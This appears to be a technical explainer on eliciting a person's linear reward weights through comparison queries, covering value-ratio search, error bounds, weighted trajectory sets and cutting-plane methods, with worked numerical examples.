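Each ratio gives one linear equation in the weights. If $\pi_i$ is worth $\hat\alpha_i$ times as much as the benchmark, then $\langle w, \hat\alpha_i\phi(\pi_1) - \phi(\pi_i)\rangle = 0$. These $d-1$ equations leave the length of $w$ undetermined, so the learner adds one more, $\langle w, \phi(\pi_1)\rangle = 1$, which makes the benchmark's value the unit of measurement. In matrix form,

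$$\hat A\,\hat w = \begin{pmatrix}\phi(\pi_1)^\top\\ (\hat\alpha_2\,\phi(\pi_1)-\phi(\pi_2))^\top\\ \vdots\\ (\hat\alpha_d\,\phi(\pi_1)-\phi(\pi_d))^\top\end{pmatrix}\hat w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\ \vdots\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the example, the equations are $8w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ and $4.25w_1 - 6.4375w_2 = 0$. The solution is about $(0.1073, 0.0708)$, so the estimated ratio $w_1/w_2$ is about 1.515, while the true ratio is 1.5. The learner then computes each candidate's estimated value.

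| Policy | Estimated value, with A as the unit | True value, with A as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.781 | 0.786 |
| C | 1.069 | 1.071 |
| D | 0.891 | 0.893 |

The learner returns C, which is the best policy for this person. If the candidates are all the policies of an MDP instead of a list, the learner finds the best one by planning once with $\hat w$ as the reward weights.

The search estimated the ratio more precisely than this choice required. C's value vector is $0.6\,\phi(A) + 0.6\,\phi(B)$, so its estimated value is $0.6(1+\hat\alpha)$. This exceeds A's value of 1 if $\hat\alpha > 2/3$ and B's value of $\hat\alpha$ if $\hat\alpha < 3/2$, so any estimate between 2/3 and 3/2 selects C.

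When $d < k$, the equations have infinitely many solutions, but the learner can use any of them. They all give the basis policies the same estimated values, which determine the value of every other candidate. If the candidates are listed explicitly, the learner could combine the ratios directly without estimating the weights.

### How much value the choice can lose

Shao and colleagues prove two bounds on the difference in value between the best policy and the one the learner returns. Theorem 1 covers the method as described so far. With on the order of $k\log(k/\eta)$ queries, the loss is at most of order

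$$\big(\sqrt k+1\big)^{d+14/3}\,\eta^{1/3}.$$

The exponent in the theorem differs slightly from the $d + 16/3$ at the end of its proof. This matters less than the bound's main weakness, which is that it grows exponentially with $d$. Shao and colleagues consider that growth acceptable when there are only a few features.

Theorem 2 avoids the exponential factor by changing the method. The learner drops every basis policy from the first one whose component in its new direction is at or below a cut-off $\delta$, and solves the equations that remain. These may have many solutions that disagree about the candidates, so the learner takes the shortest one, which gives no weight to the directions it dropped. With $\delta = k^{5/3}\eta^{1/3}$, the loss is at most of order

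$$k^{13/6}\,\eta^{1/3}.$$

With nine features and nine dimensions, the factor multiplying $\eta^{1/3}$ is about 170 million in Theorem 1 and about 117 in Theorem 2.

Both bounds leave out a factor of $(C_V^2\|w^*\|^2/v^*)^{2/3}$, where $C_V = \sqrt k\,H$ is an upper limit on the length of a value vector when every feature is between 0 and 1 at each step. The loss can therefore grow with the horizon, and since $C_V$ contains another $\sqrt k$, the full power of $k$ in Theorem 2 is $17/6$. Even without this factor, Theorem 1 gives a bound of about 280 in the four-policy example, where no policy is worth more than 30. The theorems are useful for showing how the loss scales, but not for predicting how well the method will do on a particular problem.

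The bounds describe how well the learner can serve a person with a given $\eta$, which the learner can't change. Someone with a smaller $\eta$ notices finer differences, answers a few more questions, and gets a policy with a smaller loss. If the learner fixes the number of questions in advance, that number also limits its accuracy.

The cut-off in Theorem 2 is hard to choose because a sensible choice requires knowing $\eta$. If the cut-off is above 7.28 in the example, the learner drops B. The shortest weight vector that gives A a value of 1 is then $(0.118, 0.029)$, under which C is worth only 0.88, so the learner returns A. Shao and colleagues propose estimating $\eta$ by asking the person to compare the benchmark with a slightly diluted copy of itself. A person with $\eta = 0.5$ notices the difference between A and its diluted copy once the copy's chance of doing nothing exceeds $0.5/28$,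 or about 1.8%.

This yields $\eta$ only as a fraction of the benchmark's value. A person whose weights and threshold are both 100 times larger gives the same answers, but the formula $k^{5/3}\eta^{1/3}$ gives a cut-off 4.6 times larger. The proof uses a longer expression, $(C_V^4k^5\|w^*\|\eta/v^{*2})^{1/3}$, which is the same for both people. But $\|w^*\|$ and $v^*$ are unknown, so the learner has to guess a constant.

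### Where the cube root comes from

Let $w' = w^*/V(\pi_1)$ be the true weights in the same units as the estimate. If no candidate's estimated value is off by more than $e$, the returned policy $\hat\pi$ can't be much worse than the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\langle w',\phi(\pi^*)\rangle \le \langle \hat w,\phi(\pi^*)\rangle + e \le \langle \hat w,\phi(\hat\pi)\rangle + e \le \langle w',\phi(\hat\pi)\rangle + 2e .$$

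The middle step holds because the learner picked the policy with the largest estimated value. The loss is therefore at most $2e\,V(\pi_1)$, and we only need to bound $e$.

A bound on the distance between $\hat w$ and $w'$ would not help, because the weights can be far off in a short direction even when the values are accurate. In another example from Shao and colleagues, the basis policies are at $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,t,-t)$, and the person's first weight is 1. If both ratios are too high by $e_\alpha$, the estimates of the second and third weights are off by

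$$\frac{e_\alpha}{2}\Big(1+\frac1t\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e_\alpha}{2}\Big(1-\frac1t\Big).$$

With $t = 0.01$ and $e_\alpha = 0.1$, the second weight is about 5 too high and the third about 5 too low. But no policy's second and third features differ by more than $2t = 0.02$, the difference for the policy at $(1,t,-t)$, so the two errors almost cancel in every policy's value. Shao and colleagues calculate that no policy's value is off by more than $(1+\sqrt2)e_\alpha$, or about 0.24.

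The general proof separates long directions from short ones with the same cut-off $\delta$ as Theorem 2. Because of how the learner chose the basis, no policy has a component of more than $\sqrt k\,\delta$ in any dropped direction. Ignoring those directions therefore changes a policy's value by at most $\sqrt k\,\delta\,\|w'\|$, which is small when $\delta$ is small.

The directions the learner keeps cause a different error. The true weights are perpendicular to every row $\alpha_i\phi(\pi_1) - \phi(\pi_i)$, so the learner finds their direction by looking for a vector perpendicular to the estimated rows. An error in a ratio turns the corresponding row, by an angle of up to $e_\alpha C_V/\delta$. The rows may also lie at narrow angles to one another, in which case a small turn in one row tilts the subspace they span by much more. This can magnify the error by another factor proportional to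 $1/\delta$. The total error in a policy's value is therefore at most of the form

$$\frac{a\,e_\alpha}{\delta^2} + b\,\delta ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $\delta$ or $e_\alpha$.

A high cut-off $\delta$ makes the second term large, and a low one makes the first term large. Suppose $a = b = 1$ and $e_\alpha = 0.001$. The sum is 0.31 when $\delta = 0.3$, 0.2 when $\delta = 0.1$, and 1.14 when $\delta = 0.03$. It is smallest at $\delta = (2a e_\alpha/b)^{1/3}$, where both terms are proportional to $e_\alpha^{1/3}$. Since $e_\alpha$ is proportional to $\eta$, the bounds in both theorems grow with the cube root of $\eta$, so a person a thousand times more discerning lowers the bound only by a factor of ten.

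In Theorem 1, the learner keeps every direction, and $\delta$ appears only in the proof. Shao and colleagues therefore have to bound the difference between the full estimate and the estimate without the short directions. Errors compound from one direction to the next, which gives the factor of $\sqrt k+1$ for each direction.

### Whether the cube root is necessary

Shao and colleagues leave open whether $\eta^{1/3}$ is the best possible dependence. They suggest that bounding the errors in the policies' values directly, instead of through the weights, might improve it. No later paper seems to have addressed the question for their method, but an inequality in their proof is enough to replace the cube root with a linear dependence on $\eta$.

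Suppose a candidate's value vector is $\sum_i c_i\,\phi(\pi_i)$. Its estimated value is then $c_1 + \sum_{i\ge2}c_i\hat\alpha_i$, and its true value in the same units is $c_1 + \sum_{i\ge2}c_i\alpha_i$. The error is

$$\sum_{i=2}^d c_i\,(\hat\alpha_i-\alpha_i),$$

which is proportional to the errors in the ratios. A cube root could only come from the coefficients, but these depend on the value vectors and not on the person's answers. The inequality limits every policy's component in the new direction of $\pi_i$ to $\sqrt k$ times that of $\pi_i$ itself, so the last coefficient is at most $\sqrt k$ in size. Working backwards from it, the coefficient of $\pi_i$ is at most $\sqrt k(\sqrt k+1)^{d-i}$. Adding these up and using the bound on the ratio errors gives

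$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 4k\,\eta\,\Big[\big(\sqrt k+1\big)^{d-1}-1\Big].$$

For the four-policy example with $\eta = 0.5$, this is about 5.7. The bound has no hidden constant and doesn't depend on the horizon. It still grows exponentially with $d$, because the coefficients might grow exponentially too.

A barycentric spanner, the kind of basis whose coefficients are all between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, removes the exponential factor as well. The benchmark is then the basis policy the person likes best, to within $\eta$. If it is worth at least $\eta$, no other basis policy can be worth more than twice as much, so the search can start at 2 and each ratio is off by at most $2\eta/V(\pi_1)$. A candidate's estimated value is then off by at most $\lambda(d-1)$ times this amount, so

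$$\text{loss} \;\le\; 4\lambda(d-1)\,\eta ,$$

provided the basis policies have nonnegative values. With nine dimensions and $\lambda = 2$, the value that *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* uses, the loss is at most $64\eta$. In the four-policy example, A and B are a spanner with $\lambda = 1$, so the bound is 2. The learner needs more planning to find such a basis, but no more answers from the person. The cube root is therefore a product of the proof and doesn't reflect a limit on what comparisons can reveal.

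The nearest later result, in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024), removes the threshold. It assumes that the person answers exactly, however small the difference, and that the learner can construct a pair of options with any query direction. The algorithm keeps the set of weights consistent with the answers so far and cuts it roughly in half with each query, one dimension at a time. It finds all $k$ weights to within $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $k\log(\sqrt k/\varepsilon)$ queries, or about 30 for five features and an accuracy of 0.01.

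This is close to the query count of Shao and colleagues, but the accuracy means something different. In the setting of Ge and colleagues, the learner sets $\varepsilon$ and can make it arbitrarily small by asking more questions. But a person with a threshold would start answering "indistinguishable" once the cuts became fine enough. The assumption that the learner can construct any query direction is also strong when the options are policies, because the environment limits which value vectors exist.

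Ge and colleagues also show why it matters that the learner chooses the queries. If someone else picks the pairs, and one option in each pair is better on every feature, then everyone with nonnegative weights gives the same answers, and the learner can't estimate the weights however many answers it has.

### When "do nothing" isn't worth zero

The ratios are correct only if doing nothing is worth exactly zero to the person. If doing nothing has nonzero feature totals that the learner knows, the learner can fix this by subtracting them from every value vector. The differences between policies stay the same, and so do the person's answers. The guarantee for the benchmark then requires that no candidate does worse than "do nothing" on any feature.

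A harder case is a person who values doing nothing for reasons the features don't capture. Suppose an evening at home is worth 12 to the person in the example. A mixture that runs A with probability $p$ is then worth $28p + 12(1-p)$, which equals B's value of 22 at $p = 0.625$. The search stops there, so the learner estimates C's value at $0.6 \times 1.625 = 0.975$ and returns A, and the person loses 2 units of value. The learner makes this mistake once the evening at home is worth more than about 10.

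Attitudes to risk cause a similar error, because every mixture is a gamble in which the person might get nothing. Someone who dislikes gambles will want a higher chance of A before giving up a guaranteed B, so the estimated ratio comes out too high. If the ratio is above 1, the gamble is over B instead, and the estimate comes out too low. Risk aversion therefore pulls every ratio towards 1, making the basis policies look more alike than they are.

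The method also needs an option that really amounts to doing nothing. In the coffee-bean example of Shao and colleagues, the learner mixes a coffee with "do nothing" by diluting it with water. This assumes that coffee at half strength is half as good, and many coffee drinkers would disagree. A coin toss between an undiluted cup and no coffee would avoid this assumption, but the person might find the gamble harder to judge.

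### When the environment is unknown

The learner needs the environment's transition probabilities to compute value vectors. If these are unknown, Shao and colleagues suggest first learning a model of the environment and then running their method in that model. The loss then includes errors from both steps.

Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, calculates how much data a closely related task requires. The learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. It collects one set of samples, and from these it must be able to produce an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy for any nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples this takes is

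$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{|\mathcal S|,\log(ek)\},$$

where $H$ is now the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ for discount factor $\gamma$. Wang also proves a matching lower bound. Earlier guarantees for this discounted setting grew in proportion to the number of features. Here, an increase from 5 features to 50 raises the last factor only from 2.6 to 4.9, so a longer list of features costs little extra data. The learner can also collect the samples before it meets any user and reuse them for everyone.

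The result doesn't cover everything a preference learner does, such as planning with possibly negative reward weights to find basis policies. Wang's second guarantee holds for all bounded rewards, but it needs more samples, with a factor of $|\mathcal S|$ in place of the logarithm. Both guarantees concern only the quality of the returned policies, but a preference learner also needs accurate value vectors for the basis policies because it infers the weights from them.

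### When the threshold isn't consistent

The method tolerates some variation in the person's threshold. The bound on the ratios requires only that every stated preference is correct and that the person never answers "indistinguishable" when the difference exceeds $\eta$. Someone who is more attentive on some questions than on others still meets both conditions. If they never answer "indistinguishable", the learner can stop when the remaining range is narrow enough.

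If the person's threshold were perfectly consistent, the learner could get more information from it than the search does. Shao and colleagues say that the threshold makes it impossible to recover $w^*$ exactly, which is true if the search stops at the first "indistinguishable". But the learner could continue and find both edges of the indistinguishable range. In the example, the person prefers B until the probability of A reaches $21.5/28$, and prefers the mixture once it exceeds $22.5/28$. The midpoint, $22/28$, is exactly the true ratio, and the learner could estimate it as closely as needed with more queries. However, real thresholds are unlikely to be sharp or symmetrical enough to rely on this.

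A single wrong answer, however, can make the search fail. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person has a 27% chance of mistakenly preferring the mixture at a trial ratio of 0.75, where B is better by only 1. If that happens, the learner discards everything above 0.75, including the true ratio of 0.786. Every later trial ratio is below 0.75, where B is better by more than 1. The person correctly prefers B each time and never answers "indistinguishable", so the algorithm as written never stops.

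The answer "indistinguishable" can also mislead the learner if it records a refusal to choose, which Drago and colleagues distinguish from indifference. Suppose the person refuses to answer the first question, which compares A with a one-in-four chance of B, and the program records this as "indistinguishable". The search stops at once with an estimated ratio of 4. B then has the largest estimated value, so the learner returns it, although it is the worst of the four policies for this person. A separate "can't decide" answer would let the learner move on to another question.

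*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) models noisy answers by assuming that people have no direct access to a policy's true value, and that each comparison adds random noise to the values of both policies. Ge and colleagues repeat each query and take the majority answer. If the vote is too close to call, the algorithm treats the true weights as close to the boundary it is testing and stops searching in that dimension.

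Each query needs more repetitions as the search approaches the ratio, because the differences in value shrink. At a trial ratio of 0.75, the difference is 1, and under Bradley–Terry noise it takes about 20 repetitions for the majority answer to be right 99% of the time. At 0.78125, the difference is 0.125, and it takes about 1,400. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* instead uses a Bayesian method, which makes weights less probable when they conflict with an answer but doesn't rule them out, so later answers can correct an earlier mistake.

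## What the person is asked to compare

The methods so far assume that the person can compare two policies, but a person can't look at a policy directly. Shao and colleagues ask how anyone could judge a car's safety from a long list of states and actions such as "turning left". The learner has to show something easier to judge, such as the policy's average results, one sampled run, or a small set of weighted runs.

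### Average results

When reward is linear, the person only needs to judge each policy's average results, which make up its value vector. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* tested such comparisons with people. Fifty crowd workers compared job offers by salary, days worked from home and length of probation. They followed a written description of someone else's priorities and answered about 15 pairwise queries in a minute. Two traffic experts in Amsterdam compared traffic-control settings by 11 measures of delay and queue length, averaged over ten simulated runs. They were satisfied after 22 and 20 pairwise queries, but ended up with different settings. When they ranked the settings instead, they chose the same one. With only two experts, we can't tell whether they agreed because of the change in query format.

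Averages don't show how much the results vary from run to run. This variation makes no difference in the linear model, but it might matter to a person. The person also has to know what a feature total means, which is easy for minutes saved and harder for the smoothness of a robot's movements.

### One run of each policy

People usually find it easier to watch behaviour than to read numbers about it. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people watched pairs of robot videos side by side and picked the better one in each pair, with no ties allowed. Each person judged 50 pairs for each of two tasks.

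Comparisons between videos of single runs can mislead a learner that treats them as comparisons between policies. Suppose one policy returns +4 or −4 with equal chance, for an average of 0, and another always returns 1. The second policy is better, but the first wins half of all single-run comparisons. With more comparisons, the share settles at 50%, so the learner concludes that the policies are equally good. If the chance of +4 rises to 60%, the first policy wins most comparisons, even though its average of 0.8 is still lower.

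An option can win most single-run comparisons and still be worse on average. In an example from Shao and colleagues, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. Driving averages 54 minutes and wins 90% of single-run comparisons. If the chance of an accident doubles to 20%, driving averages 68 minutes, longer than the subway, but still wins 80% of the comparisons.

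The previous section's search for value ratios would also fail if the person compared single runs. A single run of a mixture of A and "do nothing" shows the person either A or nothing. They prefer A to B and B to nothing whatever the mixing probability, so their answers give no information about the ratio.

Statistical methods avoid the error by fitting each answer to the features of the two trajectories shown, not to the policies' averages. *CRED* models answers this way. Suppose the only feature is the return itself, with an unknown weight $w$. When the person sees +4 against 1, the query direction is 3 and the log-odds of choosing the first run are $3w$, so a person with $w = 1$ chooses it about 95% of the time. When they see −4 against 1, the log-odds are $-5w$, and the same person chooses the first run about 0.7% of the time. The learner can recover $w = 1$ from either group of answers,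 usually by maximum likelihood. It then applies this weight to the policies' averages, 0 and 1, and correctly returns the second policy.

If the learner had pooled the answers instead, the first policy's share would have been about 48%, which implies a value difference of only 0.08 when the true difference is 1. With the statistical remedy, the random draw affects which question the person answers but doesn't distort what the learner infers from the answer.

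This depends on the noise being informative. Skalse and colleagues give a general test, under which a source of data is sufficient if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same decision. In a random environment, comparisons of single trajectories can fail this test when the answers come without noise, so the learner then has to ask about averages or gambles.

### Weighted sets of trajectories

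Shao and colleagues propose showing the person a weighted trajectory set, which contains at most $k+1$ trajectories that the policy could produce. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the weighted average of the trajectories' feature totals equals the policy's value vector. If the person judges a set by its weighted average, they give the same answers as they would about the policies themselves, so the learner keeps the same guarantees without asking more questions.

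Such a set always exists by Carathéodory's theorem. Any weighted average of points in $k$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $k+1$ of them, so three points are always enough in a plane. The theorem applies here because a policy's value vector is an average of its trajectories' feature totals.

The proof also shows how to shrink a set. Take $k+2$ trajectories with feature totals $\mu_i$ and weights $p_i$, and find numbers $x_i$, not all zero, such that

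$$\sum_i x_i\mu_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i x_i = 0 .$$

These are $k+1$ equations in $k+2$ unknowns, so a solution always exists. Replacing each weight $p_i$ with $p_i - \gamma x_i$ changes neither the average nor the sum of the weights. The learner increases $\gamma$ from zero until a weight reaches zero, then drops that trajectory. It repeats this until at most $k+1$ trajectories remain. Shao and colleagues call this procedure C4.

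For example, suppose there are two features and policy C, whose value vector is $(6,6)$, produces four different journeys, one of which is a breakdown.

| Journey | Feature totals | Probability | $x_i$ | Weight after C4 | Weight if $x$ is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and scenic | (8, 8) | 0.4 | 7 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| Fast | (8, 4) | 0.3 | −6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Scenic | (2, 8) | 0.2 | −4 | 1/3 | 0 |
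| Breakdown | (0, 0) | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 1/4 |

The numbers $x_i$ sum to zero, and so do their products with each feature ($56 - 48 - 8 = 0$ for time saved and $56 - 24 - 32 = 0$ for scenery). The breakdown's weight reaches zero first, at $\gamma = 1/30$. The other three journeys still average $(6,6)$, so the person with weights $(3,2)$ still values the set at 30.

Multiplying every $x_i$ by −1 gives an equally valid solution, with the result in the last column. That set also averages $(6,6)$, but it has a one-in-four chance of a breakdown. C4 doesn't produce this set, because it uses the sign that makes a weight reach zero soonest. Both sets represent the same policy exactly, but the true chance of a breakdown is 10%, so the weights are not forecasts. Someone who dreads breakdowns might accept one set and reject the other.

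### Building a set one step at a time

C4 starts from a list of trajectories, and the full list is usually far too long. With 10 states and 20 steps, there can be $10^{20}$ trajectories. Shao and colleagues instead build trajectories one step at a time and compress the set after each step.

For a fixed policy $\pi$, the learner first computes $\psi(s,h)$, the expected feature totals over the last $h$ steps when starting from state $s$. It does this by working backwards from the end of the episode:

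$$\psi(s,h+1) = \phi(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\psi(s',h).$$

A partial trajectory $\tau$ that has reached state $s_t$ after $t$ steps then has expected final totals of

$$J(\tau) = \phi(\tau) + \psi(s_t, H-t).$$

The learner lists the partial trajectories possible after one step, weights them by their probabilities, and uses C4 to reduce them to at most $k+1$. It then extends each remaining trajectory to every possible next state and splits the trajectory's weight according to the transition probabilities. This leaves the average of $J$ unchanged, because $J(\tau)$ already averages over the next states. The learner compresses the set again and continues until the trajectories have length $H$, when $J$ is each trajectory's feature total.

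With one feature, the learner keeps at most two partial trajectories. Suppose the first step leads to states with expected totals of 2, 5 and 8, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the average is 5.3. C4 drops the state with total 2 and keeps the average at 5.3 by giving 5 a weight of 0.9 and 8 a weight of 0.1. If the state with total 5 then leads to 4 or 6 with equal chance and the other stays at 8, the weights of 4, 6 and 8 are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Compressing again drops 8 and gives 4 a weight of 0.35 and 6 a weight of 0.65, which still average 5.3.

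Each round compresses at most $(k+1)|\mathcal S|$ vectors, at a cost of order $k^3$ per vector. Over $H$ rounds, and including the computation of $\psi$, the running time is of order

$$k^4H|\mathcal S| + kH|\mathcal S|^2 .$$

For two features, 10 states and 20 steps, this is 7,200 operations before constant factors. Shao and colleagues also describe an alternative that treats the policy as a flow of probability through a network with one layer of states per time step. The learner repeatedly picks a path with positive flow, records it as a trajectory, and subtracts the largest amount that the whole path can carry. It then compresses the recorded trajectories with C4. The whole method takes on the order of $H^2|\mathcal S|^2 + k^3H|\mathcal S|^2$ operations, or 56,000 in the same example.

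These algorithms are for deterministic policies, but a mixture with "do nothing" needs only one extra trajectory, which C4 can absorb.

### Why not just sample several runs?

A simpler approach is to sample many trajectories from each policy and weight them equally. To estimate every feature's average to within $\varepsilon'$ with high probability, the learner needs on the order of $\log k/\varepsilon'^2$ trajectories. An accuracy of 0.1 takes around a hundred, already more than most people would want to watch.

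Shao and colleagues mainly object that samples miss rare events. Suppose one car crashes once in 1,000 runs and another once in 10,000. If the learner samples 100 runs of each, there is about a 90% chance that neither sample contains a crash. A person who cares only about safety then can't tell the cars apart, although one is ten times as dangerous.

An exact set must include a crash if one of the features counts crashes, because a set of crash-free trajectories would average zero on that feature. If no feature counts crashes, C4 can remove them, as it removed the breakdown from policy C. Even when a crash appears, the person has to weigh a chance of 0.001 against one of 0.0001, and both are hard to picture.

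### Imagined outcomes

Since only feature totals matter, the learner could make them up instead of taking them from real trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this for tasks where running the environment is costly or dangerous. In its method, EARS, two language models first talk to each other, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, and produce a short list of measurable features with a plausible range for each feature's total. EARS then creates imagined trajectories by drawing each total at random from its range. For pandemic policy, the person might compare a strict lockdown with few critical cases to looser rules with more cases.

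EARS considers only pairs that differ in at most two features, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect to be easier to judge. From these, it selects the pairs on which its current reward estimates disagree most. Imagined totals also let the learner choose query directions much more freely.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS in simulators of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two reward functions for each. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories, on a scale where 1 means the same order as the true reward and 0 means no relation. After 2,000 noisy simulated answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards. When EARS used the environment's raw variables as features, the insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07 because its questions came to focus on variables unrelated to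 the goal.

In another experiment, a language model answered the questions using the kind of description a careful person might write of the goals. The insulin scores were 0.85 and 0.89, compared with 0.27 and 0.79 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. Writing the reward directly worked better for one of the traffic goals.

EARS also matched or beat methods that learned from real trajectories. But those methods fitted neural networks to raw observations and used random pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imagining the trajectories. The simulated answers also came from a version of the true reward fitted to the ranking of the same 500 test trajectories, which may inflate the scores.

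Whether it is useful to ask about an impossible outcome depends on how the person reads the question. If they judge only the feature totals, their answer is valid evidence about the weights. *RENEW* (2026) points out that a person may prefer a run that teleports through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner. This preference shows that the person values speed, and it is harmless if the environment is known, because the planner can't choose the impossible run. If the learner is also learning how the environment works, such answers can reward it for exploiting errors in its model. Shao and colleagues exclude impossible trajectories from their sets, and *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies* shows users only achievable results, partly to avoid raising unrealistic expectations.

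Some methods keep hypothetical behaviour closer to reality. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) uses a learned model of the environment to keep invented runs realistic, though users label the runs with rewards instead of comparing them. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) presents an earlier version of *CRED*, which redesigns the environment and has people rank trajectories generated there.

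### Evidence from people

No published study seems to have tested whether people can compare weighted trajectory sets. Shao and colleagues suggest that they can and give the airport journey as an example, but report no experiment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason about imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible, and propose a study with domain experts.

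The nearest evidence comes from *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which tested an interface for comparing groups of behaviours on video. The interface clusters similar behaviours, and the user picks two groups and says which is closer to the goal. In an evaluation with experts, this produced 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison. In simulations of six tasks, it led to policies with 69% higher returns on average.

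Part of this gain arises because the program converts each answer about two groups into several pairwise preferences between their members. When Kompatscher and colleagues gave every method the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the algorithm did worse than pairs. Groups chosen by the simulated user still did better than pairs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The most important difference here between the groups and weighted sets is that the groups have no weights and work best when their members are similar, whereas a weighted set for a risky policy has to mix good and bad runs. The simulated user skipped comparisons in which the two groups' rewards overlapped substantially, so it would have skipped a comparison of +4 and −4 against a certain 1.

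A researcher could directly test whether people judge weighted sets as the theory assumes by asking someone to compare Policy C's two compressed sets, one with no breakdown and the other with a one-in-four chance of a breakdown. A person who judges by weighted averages should call the sets indistinguishable. If the person clearly prefers one set, the guarantees don't apply to them, because their answers depend on something other than the policy's value vector.

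## Narrowing the possible weights with each answer

An exact answer restricts the possible weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, however the learner presents the options. After several answers, $w^*$ must lie where all the half-spaces overlap. A learner can track this overlap and choose each question to shrink it, instead of estimating value ratios one at a time.

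Exact answers don't depend on the length of $w$, so the learner can rescale the weights to sum to 1. With $d$ nonnegative weights, the region then has $d-1$ dimensions. In the four-policy example it is a line segment, because the weight on time saved, $w_1$, determines the weight on scenery. The segment runs from $w_1 = 0$ to $w_1 = 1$, and the person's true $w_1$ is 0.6.

If the person has an indifference threshold $\eta$, the answers still give linear constraints on $w$. If $\eta$ is unknown, the learner can treat it as another variable, because the constraints are linear in $w$ and $\eta$ together.

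### Cutting through the centre

If a question's boundary passes near the edge of the region, one answer removes almost all of the region and the other removes almost none. To guarantee that either answer removes a substantial share, the boundary should pass near the middle. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that, in any number of dimensions, a hyperplane through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at most a fraction $1-1/e$ of its volume, about 63%, on either side.

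The worst case is a cone cut through its centre of gravity, parallel to its base, because the slices of a convex region can't taper in a way that curves inwards. In $n$ dimensions, a cone's centre of gravity lies $n/(n+1)$ of the way from the tip to the base, so the piece at the tip has a fraction $(n/(n+1))^n$ of the volume. This fraction is 1/2 for a line segment and 4/9 for a triangle, and it falls towards $1/e$ as $n$ grows. The other piece therefore never exceeds $1-1/e$ of the volume.

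After $Q$ central cuts, at most $(1-1/e)^Q$ of the volume remains. A copy of the original region shrunk by a factor $s$ in every direction has $s^{d-1}$ of the volume, and the remaining region is at least that small once

$$Q \;\ge\; \frac{(d-1)\ln(1/s)}{-\ln(1-1/e)} \;\approx\; 2.2\,(d-1)\ln(1/s).$$

With five features and $s = 0.01$, this takes at most 41 questions, while perfect halving would take 27. The count grows linearly with the number of dimensions but only logarithmically with $1/s$.

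The centre of gravity is hard to compute in many dimensions, so practical methods use a point that is easier to compute. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of its distances to the region's boundaries. If answers are very hard to obtain, they recommend the volumetric centre, which removes more volume per question. Both methods need on the order of $d\log(1/s)$ questions, apart from a term for the size of the initial region. For each question, the learner constructs two trajectories whose feature totals differ in the required direction, and it can round the numbers to make them easier to read. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so their query count relies on the general theory of cutting-plane methods.

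A learner can narrow the region to a small volume and still not know the weights well. With three features, twenty parallel cuts that each halve the region reduce its area by a factor of a million, but its length in the other direction may not change. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, raise this objection to a widely used method from market research. That method cuts through the analytic centre, roughly across the longest axis of an ellipsoid around the region, but successive cuts can be nearly parallel. The method works well in practice, but Wei and colleagues found no proof that the region shrinks to a point.

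Their own method works in rounds of $d-1$ questions. At the start of each round, the learner finds the smallest ball containing the region, then makes $d-1$ mutually perpendicular cuts through the ball's centre. Whatever the answers, the remaining piece fits in a ball whose radius is $\sqrt{1-1/(d-1)}$ times the original. With three features, two perpendicular cuts leave a quarter of a disc, which fits in a disc with 71% of the original radius.

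Ge and colleagues had already proved a stronger convergence guarantee for linear rewards in 2024, with their method of halving one dimension at a time, although Wei and colleagues present theirs as the first with an explicit rate for a deterministic method of this kind. For five features and an accuracy of 0.01, the method of Ge and colleagues needs about 30 questions, while the bound of Wei and colleagues allows up to 144 because it grows roughly with the square of the dimension. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with linear rewards, their method converged about as fast as the older one, so its advantage there is the guarantee, not speed.

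### Whether the right question exists

These counts assume that the learner can make any cut, which a fixed set of candidates may not allow. In the example, comparing A with B, A with D, or B with D cuts the segment at $w_1 = 1/2$. Comparing A with C cuts it at 2/3, and comparing B with C cuts it at 1/3. Comparing C with D does not narrow the weights, since C is better on both features. No pair cuts the segment at 3/4.

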